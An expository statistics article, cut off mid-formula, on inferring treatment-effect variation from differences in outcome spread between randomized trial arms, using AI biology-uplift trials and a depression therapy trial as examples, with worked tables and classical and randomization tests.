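# Detecting treatment effect variation from outcome variance differences between trial arms

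## What does it mean for an effect to vary, and why can a trial not observe it?

Treatment effect variation is the degree to which a treatment changes some people's outcomes more than others'. A randomized trial assigns participants by chance to a treatment or a control condition (the two "arms" of the trial). Comparing the arms gives a trustworthy estimate of the treatment's average effect, but does not directly show what the treatment did for any one person. Statisticians have therefore looked for indirect evidence, including in the spread of the results. If a treatment raised everybody's score by the same amount, the treated scores would be just as spread out as the control scores, apart from chance. A clear difference in spread or shape would mean that the gains differed from person to person. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*,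 applied a randomization test built on this idea to a large trial of Head Start, a preschool program in the United States.

The same question comes up in uplift trials, which are randomized trials that measure how much access to an AI system raises people's performance on a task, often one relevant to misuse. Researchers give some participants the AI system plus the internet and others the internet alone, then score everyone on the same work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them worked with large language models (LLMs) and 76 without, on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the LLM arm and 7% of the internet arm completed the core of the workflow. This trial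 was large for the field. A computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had one cohort of 10 people and another of 47.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive, negative or zero. This distinction matters for the study of variation. The models in the trial of Hong and colleagues frequently gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, so some people could plausibly have done worse with this help than they would have done alone.

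### Two scores per person, one of them missing

Each participant in an uplift trial has two potential outcomes: the score that person would get with the AI system, $Y_i(1)$, and the score the same person would get without it, $Y_i(0)$. The subscript $i$ stands for the participant. The individual effect is the difference between the two, and the average effect is the mean of the individual effects over all $N$ participants:

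$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0), \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tau_i .$$

The effect varies if the $\tau_i$ are not all equal.

Writing the scores this way assumes that one participant's score does not depend on which arm the others are in, and that there is only one version of the treatment (Peng Ding, *A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). Neither condition is guaranteed when the treatment is a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs on the control arm's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in that arm still reported occasional use of AI tools. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. People in the LLM arm could switch between models from three companies, so $Y_i(1)$ in that trial means the score with access to all of these models, whichever ones the participant used.

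Six invented participants are randomly assigned to two arms. A, B and C are in the AI arm, and D, E and F are in the internet arm.

| Participant | Arm | $Y_i(1)$, with AI | $Y_i(0)$, without AI | $\tau_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | 40 | ? | ? |
| B | AI | 50 | ? | ? |
| C | AI | 60 | ? | ? |
| D | internet | ? | 30 | ? |
| E | internet | ? | 40 | ? |
| F | internet | ? | 50 | ? |

Half the scores are missing in a trial of any size, because nobody can be in both arms. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Jerzy Neyman had already described it in 1923 for field trials of crop varieties, in a paper later translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman pictured one urn per variety, holding a ball for every plot of land with that plot's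 potential yield on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's ball from all the others. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, later extended the framework beyond randomized experiments.

Testing everybody twice, once with the AI system and once without, does not solve the problem, because by the second session each person has already done the task once. *A First Course in Causal Inference* treats one person at two moments as two separate experimental units, each with its own missing score. Testing twice would work if nothing carried over from one session to the next, but the experiment cannot confirm that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a light switch, one of Holland's examples, but plainly false for a novice who has just spent weeks learning to keep cells alive.

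The trial can still estimate the average effect, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. The three AI scores average 50 and the three internet scores average 40, so the estimated average effect is 10 points. The individual effects remain unknown. Here are two ways to fill in the blanks, with the invented scores from the trial unchanged and the filled-in ones in italics.

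| Participant | Equal gains: $Y_i(1)$ | $Y_i(0)$ | $\tau_i$ | Unequal gains: $Y_i(1)$ | $Y_i(0)$ | $\tau_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | *30* | 10 | 40 | *40* | 0 |
| B | 50 | *40* | 10 | 50 | *50* | 0 |
| C | 60 | *50* | 10 | 60 | *30* | 30 |
| D | *40* | 30 | 10 | *60* | 30 | 30 |
| E | *50* | 40 | 10 | *40* | 40 | 0 |
| F | *60* | 50 | 10 | *50* | 50 | 0 |

The average effect is 10 in both versions. If the gains were equal, the AI system raised everyone's score by 10. If they were unequal, it did nothing for four people and moved the other two from the bottom of the group to the top. The six recorded scores fit both versions equally well, and recruiting more people would not show which is correct. Zhang and Richardson (2025) explain in *Individual Treatment Effect* that even a very large randomized trial only partly determines how the two potential outcomes are paired within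 people.

### Measures of spread and the language of tests

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean (for a sample, statisticians divide by the number of scores minus one). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the scores. The internet arm's scores of 30, 40 and 50 have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and so do the AI arm's scores of 40, 50 and 60.

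The individual effects have a variance too, and it matters even to someone who only wants the average. Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2025), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, give the variance of the estimated average effect over all the ways chance could have split the participants into arms of sizes $n_1$ and $n_0$:

$$\frac{V_1}{n_1} + \frac{V_0}{n_0} - \frac{V_\tau}{N} .$$

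The trial can estimate $V_1$ and $V_0$, the variances of everyone's scores with and without AI, but not $V_\tau$, the variance of the individual effects. For the six participants, $V_1$ and $V_0$ are both 80 in either version of the table, while $V_\tau$ is 0 with equal gains and 240 with unequal gains. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore 7.3 points in the first case and 3.7 in the second, so we cannot tell from the recorded scores how precise the estimated average effect is. Analysts usually set the last term to zero and accept that they may be overstating the error. Neyman's advice had the same effect. The unknown in his formula was the correlation between the two potential yields of a plot, and he recommended taking it to be 1 because no experiment could estimate it directly.

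Variance summarizes the spread of the scores in a single number, while the cumulative distribution describes their whole distribution. Its value $F(y)$ is the share of scores at or below $y$. Two of the three internet scores are at or below 40, so $F_0(40) = 2/3$, and two of the three AI scores are at or below 50, so $F_1(50) = 2/3$.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the trial's if a stated hypothesis were true. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the LLM arm and 55.3% of the internet arm succeeded at growing cells, with a p-value of 0.059. If the LLMs made no difference to anyone, chance alone would put the LLM arm at least that far ahead about 6% of the time. Researchers commonly reject a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, though *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for novel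 causal claims.

Power is the probability that a test rejects the hypothesis when it is false in a stated way, so it depends on the size of the effect assumed. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) describes a doctor planning a drug trial with 126 coronavirus patients. The trial had 80% power if the drug raised survival by 25 percentage points, but roughly 20% if it raised survival by 10 points.

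### Equal effects and shifted distributions

The constant-effect hypothesis is the claim that every participant has the same individual effect, whatever its size:

$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) = \tau \quad \text{for every } i, \text{ for some } \tau .$$

R. A. Fisher's 1935 null hypothesis, that the treatment changes nobody's outcome, is the special case $\tau = 0$. Given a value of $\tau$, the hypothesis determines every outcome marked with a question mark in the table of six, and the randomization test depends on this.

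The constant-shift hypothesis is about the two distributions only. With $F_1$ and $F_0$ now standing for the scores that all participants would get with and without AI, it is the claim that

$$F_1(y) = F_0(y - \tau) \quad \text{for every } y, \text{ for some } \tau .$$

A constant effect shifts the whole distribution of outcomes by a constant amount. If AI raises every person's score by 10, the people who score at most 50 with AI are exactly those who would score at most 40 without it, and the same is true for any other pair of scores 10 points apart. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, note that this holds however the participants differ to begin with.

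The reverse does not hold, as the unequal-gains version of the table shows. The six scores are 30, 30, 40, 40, 50 and 50 without AI, and 40, 40, 50, 50, 60 and 60 with AI. The distribution shifts by exactly 10 points, although no participant gained 10 points.

Trial data can directly test only the constant-shift hypothesis. Randomization makes the AI arm a fair sample of the scores with AI and the internet arm a fair sample of the scores without it, so a trial provides evidence about $F_1$ and $F_0$. The constant-effect hypothesis concerns both of a person's scores, and a trial records only one of them. Because a constant effect would produce a constant shift, evidence against the shift is also evidence against the constant effect. But arms that look like shifted copies of each other do not prove that everyone gained the same amount. Ding and colleagues, who cite a 1984 review by the statistician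 David Cox for the shift formulation, acknowledge this gap but find it hard to imagine a practical case in which a substantial, varying effect leaves the two distributions parallel.

If the two arms' score distributions differ only by a constant shift, and the treatment keeps participants in the same order, then everyone gained the same amount. Unequal gains can produce the same shift only if some participants overtake others and the overtaking balances out at every level of the score. Some overtaking seems likely in an uplift trial, because questioning a chatbot and doing lab work take different skills. Exact balance is much less likely, but a rough balance may be enough to hide unequal gains in a small trial.

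Nobody needs to believe that the constant-effect hypothesis is literally true. Ding and colleagues assume that all effects vary in practice, and are concerned with whether the variation is large enough to matter.

### What an average leaves out

Gelman and colleagues draw several patterns of individual effects that all average 0.1. In one, everybody gains 0.1. In another, the effects vary widely and many people lose. In a third, almost everyone gains nothing while a few gain a lot. They also give the example of a drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points. Each patient either lives or dies, so the drug cannot have the same 25-point effect on everyone. It could save 250 of every 1,000 patients and make no difference to the rest, or save 350 and kill 100.

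In a trial about misuse, a few large gains are more worrying than many small ones. Suppose that 95 of 100 novices gain nothing from an AI system and the other five gain 40 points each. The average effect is 2 points, the same as if all hundred had gained 2, and it would be hard to distinguish from zero in a trial of a hundred people. Confusing these cases is tolerable if the question is what the system does for a typical user, but not if the concern is the rare novice who becomes competent.

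Researchers usually look for variation with subgroup analysis, which compares the average effect across groups that differ in a measured characteristic. Hong and colleagues checked whether the effect of LLM access on growing cells depended on nonverbal reasoning, earlier biology experience, earlier LLM experience, or how much participants searched YouTube. The smallest of the four p-values was 0.12. They could analyze only this task because too few participants succeeded at the later ones.

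This is weak evidence that the gains were uniform. Detecting a difference between subgroups takes far more data than detecting an average effect. Gelman and colleagues estimate that it takes 16 times the sample size under some reasonable assumptions. A subgroup analysis can also only find variation associated with the traits it includes. If the people who gained most were the ones who kept doubting the model's answers, and nobody measured doubt, the analysis would miss them at any sample size. Ding and colleagues use the term "idiosyncratic" for variation that the recorded traits do not explain. On a graded score, this variation may still change the spread of scores in the treated arm, even if nobody measured its cause.

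## What do unequal variances between the arms reveal?

Each participant's score with AI is the score without it plus the individual effect, and the variance of the treated scores follows from this by ordinary algebra. Start from

$$Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) + \tau_i .$$

The means obey the same relation, so subtracting them from both sides leaves each quantity as a distance from its own mean:

$$Y_i(1) - \bar Y(1) = \{Y_i(0) - \bar Y(0)\} + \{\tau_i - \tau\} .$$

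Squaring both sides gives

$$\{Y_i(1) - \bar Y(1)\}^2 = \{Y_i(0) - \bar Y(0)\}^2 + \{\tau_i - \tau\}^2 + 2\,\{Y_i(0) - \bar Y(0)\}\{\tau_i - \tau\} .$$

Averaging over all participants turns the three squares into variances. The average of the product at the end, leaving out the 2, is the covariance between unaided scores and gains. It is positive if people who would do well alone tend to gain more than average, and negative if they tend to gain less. So

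$$\operatorname{Var} Y(1) = \operatorname{Var} Y(0) + \operatorname{Var}\tau + 2\operatorname{Cov}(Y(0), \tau) .$$

If everyone gains the same amount, $\operatorname{Var}\tau$ is zero, and so is the covariance, because a constant does not vary with anything. The two variances are then equal, so if they are unequal, the effects must vary.

This conclusion holds only for the scale on which outcomes are recorded. Ding and colleagues give the example of a job training program that raises everyone's earnings by the same amount. Its effect on the logarithm of earnings still varies, because the same amount is a larger proportion of a smaller salary.

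### How unequal gains can leave the variances equal

The converse fails because a negative covariance can cancel the variance of the gains. The six invented participants of the previous section are an example. In the unequal-gains version of the table, the variance of the unaided scores is 80, the variance of the gains is 240 and the covariance is −120. The variance with AI is 80 + 240 − 2 × 120 = 80, the same as without it.

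The condition for cancellation is easier to read as a correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations (SDs) and always lies between −1 and 1. The variances match whenever

$$\operatorname{Corr}(Y(0), \tau) = -\frac{\operatorname{SD}(\tau)}{2\operatorname{SD}(Y(0))} .$$

Suppose the unaided scores and the gains both have an SD of 10, and their correlation is −0.5. The variance with AI is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, the same as without it, even though the gains vary widely. If the gains follow a bell curve around an average of 10 points, about 16% of participants do worse with AI than they would have done alone, and another 16% gain more than 20 points. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (Volkmann, 2020) simulated this case for 10,000 people at a time, in different units and with an average effect of zero.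 The ratio of the two arms' SDs was centered on 1, although the effects varied as much as the untreated outcomes did.

Luck automatically produces the exact correlation needed for the two terms to cancel. Suppose an AI system helps no one, and scores depend partly on accidents, such as a contaminated cell culture, that would fall differently in the two conditions. Someone who would have been lucky without AI has a high $Y_i(0)$ and, on average, a negative individual effect. If luck independently adds a variance of $L$ to the scores in each condition, then $\operatorname{Var}\tau = 2L$ and the covariance is $-L$, so $\operatorname{Var}\tau$ and twice the covariance sum to zero.

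Boileau, Zaki and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection*, object to the strict constant-effect hypothesis because two equivalent treatments would violate it if each came with its own random noise. They propose a looser hypothesis, which requires the average effect to be the same for every combination of recorded traits and the variance those traits leave unexplained to be the same, on average, in both arms. Unequal variances refute this hypothesis too, but equal variances do not establish it, because a change in the variance the traits explain could offset a change in the variance they leave unexplained. Boileau and colleagues expect such offsets to be uncommon.

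Researchers disagree about what a variance ratio near 1 implies. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* calls a constant effect "a simple and believable interpretation" of equal variances, and adds that searching for predictors of response would be futile if that interpretation is correct. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed* (Galanter, Carone and colleagues, 2022) argues that a ratio near 1 does not imply little benefit from tailoring treatment, because any given ratio is compatible with many levels of benefit.

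The disagreement is about the correlation between gains and untreated outcomes, which no trial can observe. If it were zero or positive, equal variances would mean a constant effect, since nothing would offset the variance of the gains. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, calculated how much the variation in effects depends on this correlation. They used an SD ratio of 1.02, the upper end of their estimate from pooled trials, and an SD of 7.66 points for the change in depression scores on placebo. The SD of the effects is then 1.5 points with no correlation, 6.5 points with a correlation of −0.4, and 15.5 points with a correlation of −1. They judged large variation unlikely because it would require the drugs to work best in the patients whom placebo helps least, and they saw no independent reason to believe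 that.

Their argument is weaker for uplift trials. A novice who would get stuck on the first day could gain much more from the AI system than one who would finish most of the task alone. Gains are therefore quite likely to be negatively correlated with unaided performance, so matching variances are weak evidence that everyone gained the same amount.

### What the direction of the difference means

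The sign of the covariance can matter more than the size of the gains. In the earlier example, 95 of the hundred novices gain nothing and five gain 40 points each. Suppose the novices' unaided scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 10. The variance of the gains is 76 whoever the five are, but the spread of the scores with AI depends heavily on how those five would have scored without it.

| The five who gain 40 points | Covariance | SD with AI | Variance ratio |
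|---|---|---|---|
| the five weakest | −41 | 9.7 | 0.93 |
| five people of typical mixed ability | 0 | 13.3 | 1.76 |
| the five strongest | 41 | 16.1 | 2.59 |

The variance more than doubles if the five strongest novices gain, but hardly changes if the five weakest gain, because they jump from the bottom of the distribution to well above the middle. This is a problem for misuse research, because comparing variances is least sensitive to novices who could do nothing alone but become competent with AI.

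Individual effects can make the variance smaller in the treated arm only if the covariance between untreated outcomes and gains is negative, and large enough to outweigh the variance of the gains. People who would do badly without the treatment must then tend to gain more. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits this observation to Raudenbush and Bloom. Volkmann's formulas also imply that the square of the correlation must be at least 1 minus the variance ratio, so a variance ratio of 0.75 requires a correlation of −0.5 or stronger.

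A larger treated variance is compatible with a positive, zero, or mildly negative covariance. Suppose the true SDs are $S_1 = 13$ with AI and $S_0 = 10$ without it. Each row below would produce these SDs.

| Correlation of gains with unaided scores | SD of the gains | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | gains rise in strict proportion to unaided scores |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | stronger participants tend to gain more |
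| 0 | 8.3 | gains are unrelated to unaided scores |
| −0.5 | 14.7 | weaker participants tend to gain more, with wide scatter |
| −1 | 23.0 | AI reverses the order of the participants |

The treated arm can have a larger SD even if AI mainly helps less capable people, as long as its effects vary enough among people of similar ability. A larger spread therefore doesn't show that AI helps the most capable people most.

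### Bounds on the variation

The ends of that table are the limits of what the two SDs allow. To see why, write the variance of the gains in terms of $r$, the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes:

$$\operatorname{Var}\tau = S_1^2 + S_0^2 - 2\,r\,S_1 S_0 .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $r = 1$, where it equals $(S_1 - S_0)^2$, and largest at $r = -1$, where it equals $(S_1 + S_0)^2$. Taking square roots gives

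$$|S_1 - S_0| \;\le\; \operatorname{SD}(\tau) \;\le\; S_1 + S_0 .$$

If the outcome SDs in the two arms are 13 and 10 points, the SD of the individual effects is between 3 and 23 points. If both SDs are 10, it is between 0 and 20. Galanter and colleagues point out that summary statistics alone cannot narrow these ranges when the treated and untreated outcomes could have either a perfect positive or a perfect negative correlation.

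Most people would expect a participant who does well without AI to do at least somewhat better than average with it too, which would mean that $r$ is not negative. If so, the upper limit falls to $\sqrt{S_1^2 + S_0^2}$, or 16.4 points in the example. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* makes the same assumption for the part of the scores that recorded traits don't explain.

A limited score range can also lower the upper limit on the SD of the gains. Suppose novices do a task scored from 0 to 10, with a mean of 2 and an SD of 3 without AI and a mean of 3 and an SD of 4 with it. The general upper limit is 3 + 4 = 7 points. But because scores cannot be negative, the average product of each novice's two scores cannot be negative either, so the covariance of the scores is at least minus the product of the means, or −6. The variance of the gains is then at most 9 + 16 + 12 = 37, which lowers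 the upper limit to 6.1 points. Galanter and colleagues give the full version of this bound, which tends to help when the SDs are large relative to the range of the scale.

Analysts who have the individual scores can use the whole distributions. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* finds the smallest possible variation in the treatment effect by pairing the two arms' scores in the same order, lowest with lowest and highest with highest, and the largest by pairing them in opposite order. For the invented AI scores of 40, 50 and 60 and internet scores of 30, 40 and 50, same-order pairing gives three differences of 10, with an SD of 0. Opposite-order pairing gives differences of −10, 10 and 30, with an SD of 20. If two distributions have the same SD but different shapes, same-order pairing gives a lower limit above zero, while the difference in SDs gives a lower limit of zero.

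Bai and colleagues show that analysts can use the lower limit, $(S_1 - S_0)^2$, instead of zero for the variance of the individual effects when they calculate the standard error of the estimated average effect. With SDs of 13 and 10 and 50 people per arm, the standard error falls only from 2.32 to 2.30 points. The smaller value is valid only for conclusions about the participants themselves, because it would generally be too small for the wider population they came from.

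These limits refer to true SDs, which a trial can only estimate. The estimated lower limit is biased upward because it is an absolute difference, which cannot be negative. In a trial with 50 people per arm, a true SD of 10 in both arms and the same gain for everyone, chance would make the observed SDs differ by about 1.1 points on average. A statistical test is needed to judge whether an observed difference is larger than chance would produce.

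### The classical tests

The oldest approach is the F test, which divides the treated arm's sample variance by the control arm's. If the scores in both arms are normally distributed (follow a bell curve) and the true variances are equal, this ratio follows the F distribution, whose shape depends only on the sizes of the arms. Ding and colleagues note that the F test is the most powerful test available under those conditions.

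It breaks down when the scores are not normal, and large samples do not rescue it. The reason lies in how much a sample variance fluctuates from one sample to the next. In a large sample of $n$ scores with true variance $\sigma^2$, its standard error is approximately

$$\sigma^2 \sqrt{\frac{\kappa - 1}{n}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme scores occur. To compute it, express each score's distance from the mean in SDs, raise it to the fourth power and take the average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the F test has that number built in. If the true kurtosis is 9, the real standard error is $\sqrt{8/2} = 2$ times what the test allows for. Recruiting more people shrinks the real and the assumed standard error at the same rate, so the test remains wrong by a factor of 2 at any size.

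Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, simulated 1,000 trials per setting in which everyone gained the same amount. A correct test at the 0.05 level should reject equal variances in about 5% of them. They used a regression version of the variance-ratio test that rejects in the same cases as the F test. With normal scores, it rejected in 5% to 6% of trials. With a symmetric distribution whose kurtosis is 9, it rejected in 14.5% of trials with 25 people per arm and in 23.6% with 250 per arm. The error rate rises with sample size toward the roughly 33% implied by the large-sample formula. With strongly skewed (log-normal) scores, the rate rose from 51.7% to 65.5%.

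The test can also reject too rarely. Scores spread evenly over a range have a kurtosis of 1.8, and the formula implies that a large trial would reject a true hypothesis only about 0.2% of the time. A test this strict misses real differences.

Ding and colleagues give a corrected statistic that estimates the kurtosis in each arm instead of assuming it:

$$\frac{\log S_1^2 - \log S_0^2}{\sqrt{(\hat\kappa_1 - 1)/n_1 + (\hat\kappa_0 - 1)/n_0}} .$$

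If the variances are equal and the true kurtosis is finite, this quantity follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. However, the estimate of the kurtosis is unreliable because it depends on the few most extreme scores. A kurtosis calculated from 50 scores cannot exceed 50, but the log-normal distribution in Nestler and Salditt's simulations has a true kurtosis of about 114. The correction will therefore tend to be too small for skewed scores in a trial of ordinary size.

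Setting both kurtoses to 3 and working with SDs rather than variances leads to the log SD ratio, $\ln(S_1/S_0)$, whose standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n_1 - 1)} + \frac{1}{2(n_0 - 1)}} .$$

Comparing the arms by the log ratio of their SDs is attractive because it requires only the SDs and the arm sizes, which most published trials report. (Volkmann's paper has a minus sign between the two terms of the standard error formula, which would make the standard error zero for arms of equal size.) With 50 people per arm and SDs of 13 in the treated arm and 10 in the control arm, the log ratio is 0.26, its standard error is 0.14, and the p-value is about 0.07. So in a trial of 100 people, the treated scores could have a 30% larger SD without the test rejecting equal variances at the usual threshold.

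The log SD ratio relies on the assumption that outcomes are normally distributed. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* describes a rough check for skew that readers can do with only summary figures, by subtracting the lowest possible score from the mean and dividing the difference by the SD. A result below 2 suggests skew, and a result below 1 is strong evidence of it.

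Bartlett's test, from 1937, compares variances across any number of groups and has the same weakness. *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances* (2010) reports the statistician George Box's remark that Bartlett's procedure is more useful as a test of normality than of equal variances.

Howard Levene's 1960 solution turned a question about spread into a question about means. His test replaces each score with its absolute distance from the mean of its arm, then compares the average distances in the two arms as one would compare average scores. AI scores of 40, 50 and 60 become distances of 10, 0 and 10. Extreme scores count for less than in a comparison of variances because the distances are not squared, and the test estimates noise from the observed distances instead of a formula that assumes a bell curve. Brown and Forsythe's 1974 version measures distances from the median, which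 a few extreme scores cannot pull far from the rest of the data.

Glejser's test regresses the outcome on the treatment, then checks whether the absolute residuals (the sizes of the gaps between scores and the regression's predictions) are larger in one arm. With two arms and no other variables, the prediction is the arm's mean, so the calculation is essentially Levene's. The regression form has the advantage of letting analysts add participants' characteristics.

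*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) compares most of these tests. The table adds the kurtosis correction to the paper's list.

| Test | What it compares | Data it needs | Assumes normal scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F test | ratio of the variances | SDs and arm sizes | yes |
| Kurtosis-corrected ratio | log variances, scaled by estimated kurtosis | individual scores | no, but needs large samples |
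| Log SD ratio | logarithms of the SDs | SDs and arm sizes | yes |
| Bartlett | each arm's variance with the pooled variance | SDs and arm sizes | yes |
| Levene | average distance from the arm's mean | individual scores | no |
| Brown–Forsythe | average distance from the arm's median | individual scores | no |
| Glejser | size of the residuals, with other variables if wanted | individual scores | yes, according to Mills and colleagues |

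Levene's test has somewhat less power than the others if the scores are normal, but this is a minor drawback in an uplift trial where there is no reason to think they are. Alternatively, randomization can supply the correct reference distribution for any of these statistics.

### A trial of online therapy for depression

Mills and colleagues applied the classical tests to a trial of cognitive behavioral therapy that therapists delivered online to patients with depression. They chose this trial because the original analysis had already found evidence that the therapy helped patients with severe depression more than those with mild depression. A good test of spread should detect some sign of this variation.

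The trial randomly assigned 297 patients to the therapy plus usual care or to usual care while they waited. The outcome was the Beck Depression Inventory, a 21-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, with higher scores meaning worse depression. After four months, 113 patients in the therapy arm and 97 in the control arm provided scores.

| | Therapy arm: mean | SD | Control arm: mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
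| At the start | 32.8 | 8.3 | 33.5 | 9.3 |
| At four months | 14.5 | 11.2 | 22.0 | 13.5 |

The variance ratio at four months is $11.2^2 / 13.5^2$, or 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.0. The log SD ratio is −0.19 with a standard error of 0.098, so it lies 1.9 standard errors below zero.

The scores at four months were not normally distributed. The rough check for skew would have suggested this from the summary figures alone, since the means are only 1.3 and 1.6 SDs above the lowest possible score. Even so, the choice of test made little difference in this trial. The F test and the log SD ratio each gave a p-value of 0.056, Bartlett's test gave 0.057, and Levene's test gave 0.050 with distances from the mean and 0.062 with distances from the median. Glejser's test, which is nearly the same calculation as Levene's, also gave 0.050. Because every test used the same 210 scores,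 their agreement is not independent confirmation. Mills and colleagues call the results weak evidence of lower variance in the therapy arm.

If we take the ratio at face value, the smaller variance in the treated arm means the therapy must have lowered scores most among the patients who would otherwise have had the highest ones. By the identity, the correlation between untreated scores and individual effects must be between −1 and −0.56. It is negative because a benefit on this scale is a drop in the score. This pattern agrees with the original trial's finding about severity. However, the SD of the individual effects could be anywhere from 2.3 to 24.7 points, so the size of the variation remains almost entirely unknown.

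Mills and colleagues then used regressions to test whether patients' characteristics explained the difference in variance. They ran Glejser's test and a linear model that allows each arm its own residual variance. Adjusting for treatment center, sex, current antidepressant use and whether the patient's practice had a counselor slightly strengthened the evidence for a difference, with p-values of 0.037 and 0.032. When they also adjusted for the depression score at the start of the trial, the estimated difference shrank from −62 to −21 and the p-values rose to 0.42 and 0.36.

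This is what one would expect if starting severity explained the unequal spread. Untreated patients who began with severe depression would tend to stay well above the rest, while the therapy would bring such patients closer to the others. Once the regression accounts for starting severity, the arms look more alike. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference was barely detectable before adjustment and even a small reduction could make it undetectable. The confidence interval that Mills and colleagues print for the adjusted difference, −191 to −2.3, excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.36.

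Dropout is a more serious complication. By four months the trial had lost 87 of its 297 patients, 36 from the therapy arm and 51 from the control arm. The identity compares the two potential outcomes of the same group of people, and randomization guarantees comparable groups only at the start. *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout* even treats a difference in variance as a possible indicator of bias from selective dropout. Mills and colleagues checked the starting scores of the patients who remained and found no difference in variance between the arms. This makes it less likely that dropout related to initial severity produced the result, but it does not rule out that patients left because of how they were doing later.

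Mills and colleagues list further possible causes of unequal variances, including patients who do not follow the treatment and therapists who differ in skill. Both would do so by making the effect of treatment vary between patients. For example, a patient who skips the sessions gains less from being offered them. The questionnaire's minimum score of zero also makes effects vary, since a patient who would score 3 without therapy cannot improve by 10 points. The effects on the recorded score then vary even if the therapy acts on everyone's depression in the same way.

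*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* recommends treating a difference in variance as screening evidence for varying effects rather than direct proof. It lists other possible causes, including selective dropout and properties of the measurement. In an uplift trial, for example, if graders were less consistent when marking AI-assisted work, the AI arm's scores would spread out more even if the system improved everyone's work equally.

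## How does the randomization test of Ding, Feller and Miratrix work?

The classical tests for a difference in spread assume that the scores follow a particular distribution or that the sample is very large. The randomization test of Ding and colleagues needs neither assumption when the average effect is known, because it relies on the random assignment of participants to arms. If everyone gained the same known amount, an analyst could work out what each participant would have scored in the other arm, and so what the trial would have recorded under any other assignment. The p-value is the share of possible assignments in which the arms would differ at least as much as they did in the real trial.

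R. A. Fisher described randomization tests in 1935. They require knowing how the trial assigned people to arms, a test statistic, which can be any number that summarizes the difference between the arms, and a sharp hypothesis, which is one that determines every missing score. "Everyone gained 20 points" is a sharp hypothesis. Most of the difficulty in the method arises because the hypothesis "everyone gained the same amount" doesn't specify the amount, and so isn't sharp.

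### A trial of six people, worked by hand

Suppose three people in the internet arm score 40, 50 and 60, and three people in the AI arm score 45, 65 and 100. The means are 50 and 70. The variances are 100 and 775, so the variance ratio is 7.75. Suppose also, for now, that the analyst knows the average effect is 20 points.

Under the constant-effect hypothesis, AI then raises everyone's score by exactly 20. Subtracting 20 from a score in the AI arm gives what that person would have scored without AI, and adding 20 to a score in the internet arm gives what that person would have scored with it. The filled-in scores are in italics.

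| Participant | Arm | $Y_i(1)$, with AI | $Y_i(0)$, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | internet | *60* | 40 |
| H | internet | *70* | 50 |
| I | internet | *80* | 60 |
| J | AI | 45 | *25* |
| K | AI | 65 | *45* |
| L | AI | 100 | *80* |

(Readers who go to the original should know that Ding and colleagues print a minus sign where the internet arm needs a plus. Taken literally, that would give G, H and I an effect of −20 and contradict the hypothesis. *Causal Inference* (2017), a review that treats the subject as a problem of missing data, has the correct sign.)

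There are 20 ways to choose three of the six people for the AI arm. They form ten pairs, because each split into two groups of three allows either group to be the AI arm. The next table lists the groups by their unaided scores. Adding 20 to every score in the AI arm does not change its variance, so the unaided scores are enough to compute the variance ratio each draw would have produced.

| First group | Second group | Ratio if the first group gets AI | Ratio if the second group gets AI |
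|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 40, 45 | 50, 60, 80 | 0.46 | 2.15 |
| 25, 40, 50 | 45, 60, 80 | 0.51 | 1.95 |
| 25, 40, 60 | 45, 50, 80 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 25, 40, 80 | 45, 50, 60 | **13.86** | 0.07 |
| 25, 45, 50 | 40, 60, 80 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 25, 45, 60 | 40, 50, 80 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 25, 45, 80 | 40, 50, 60 | **7.75** | 0.13 |
| 25, 50, 60 | 40, 45, 80 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| 25, 50, 80 | 40, 45, 60 | 7.00 | 0.14 |
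| 25, 60, 80 | 40, 45, 50 | **31.00** | 0.03 |

Three of the 20 ratios are at least 7.75, counting the one that actually occurred, so the p-value is 3/20 = 0.15. In symbols, if $t$ is the observed statistic and $\tilde t$ is its value after a random redraw,

$$p(\tau) = \Pr(\tilde t \ge t) ,$$

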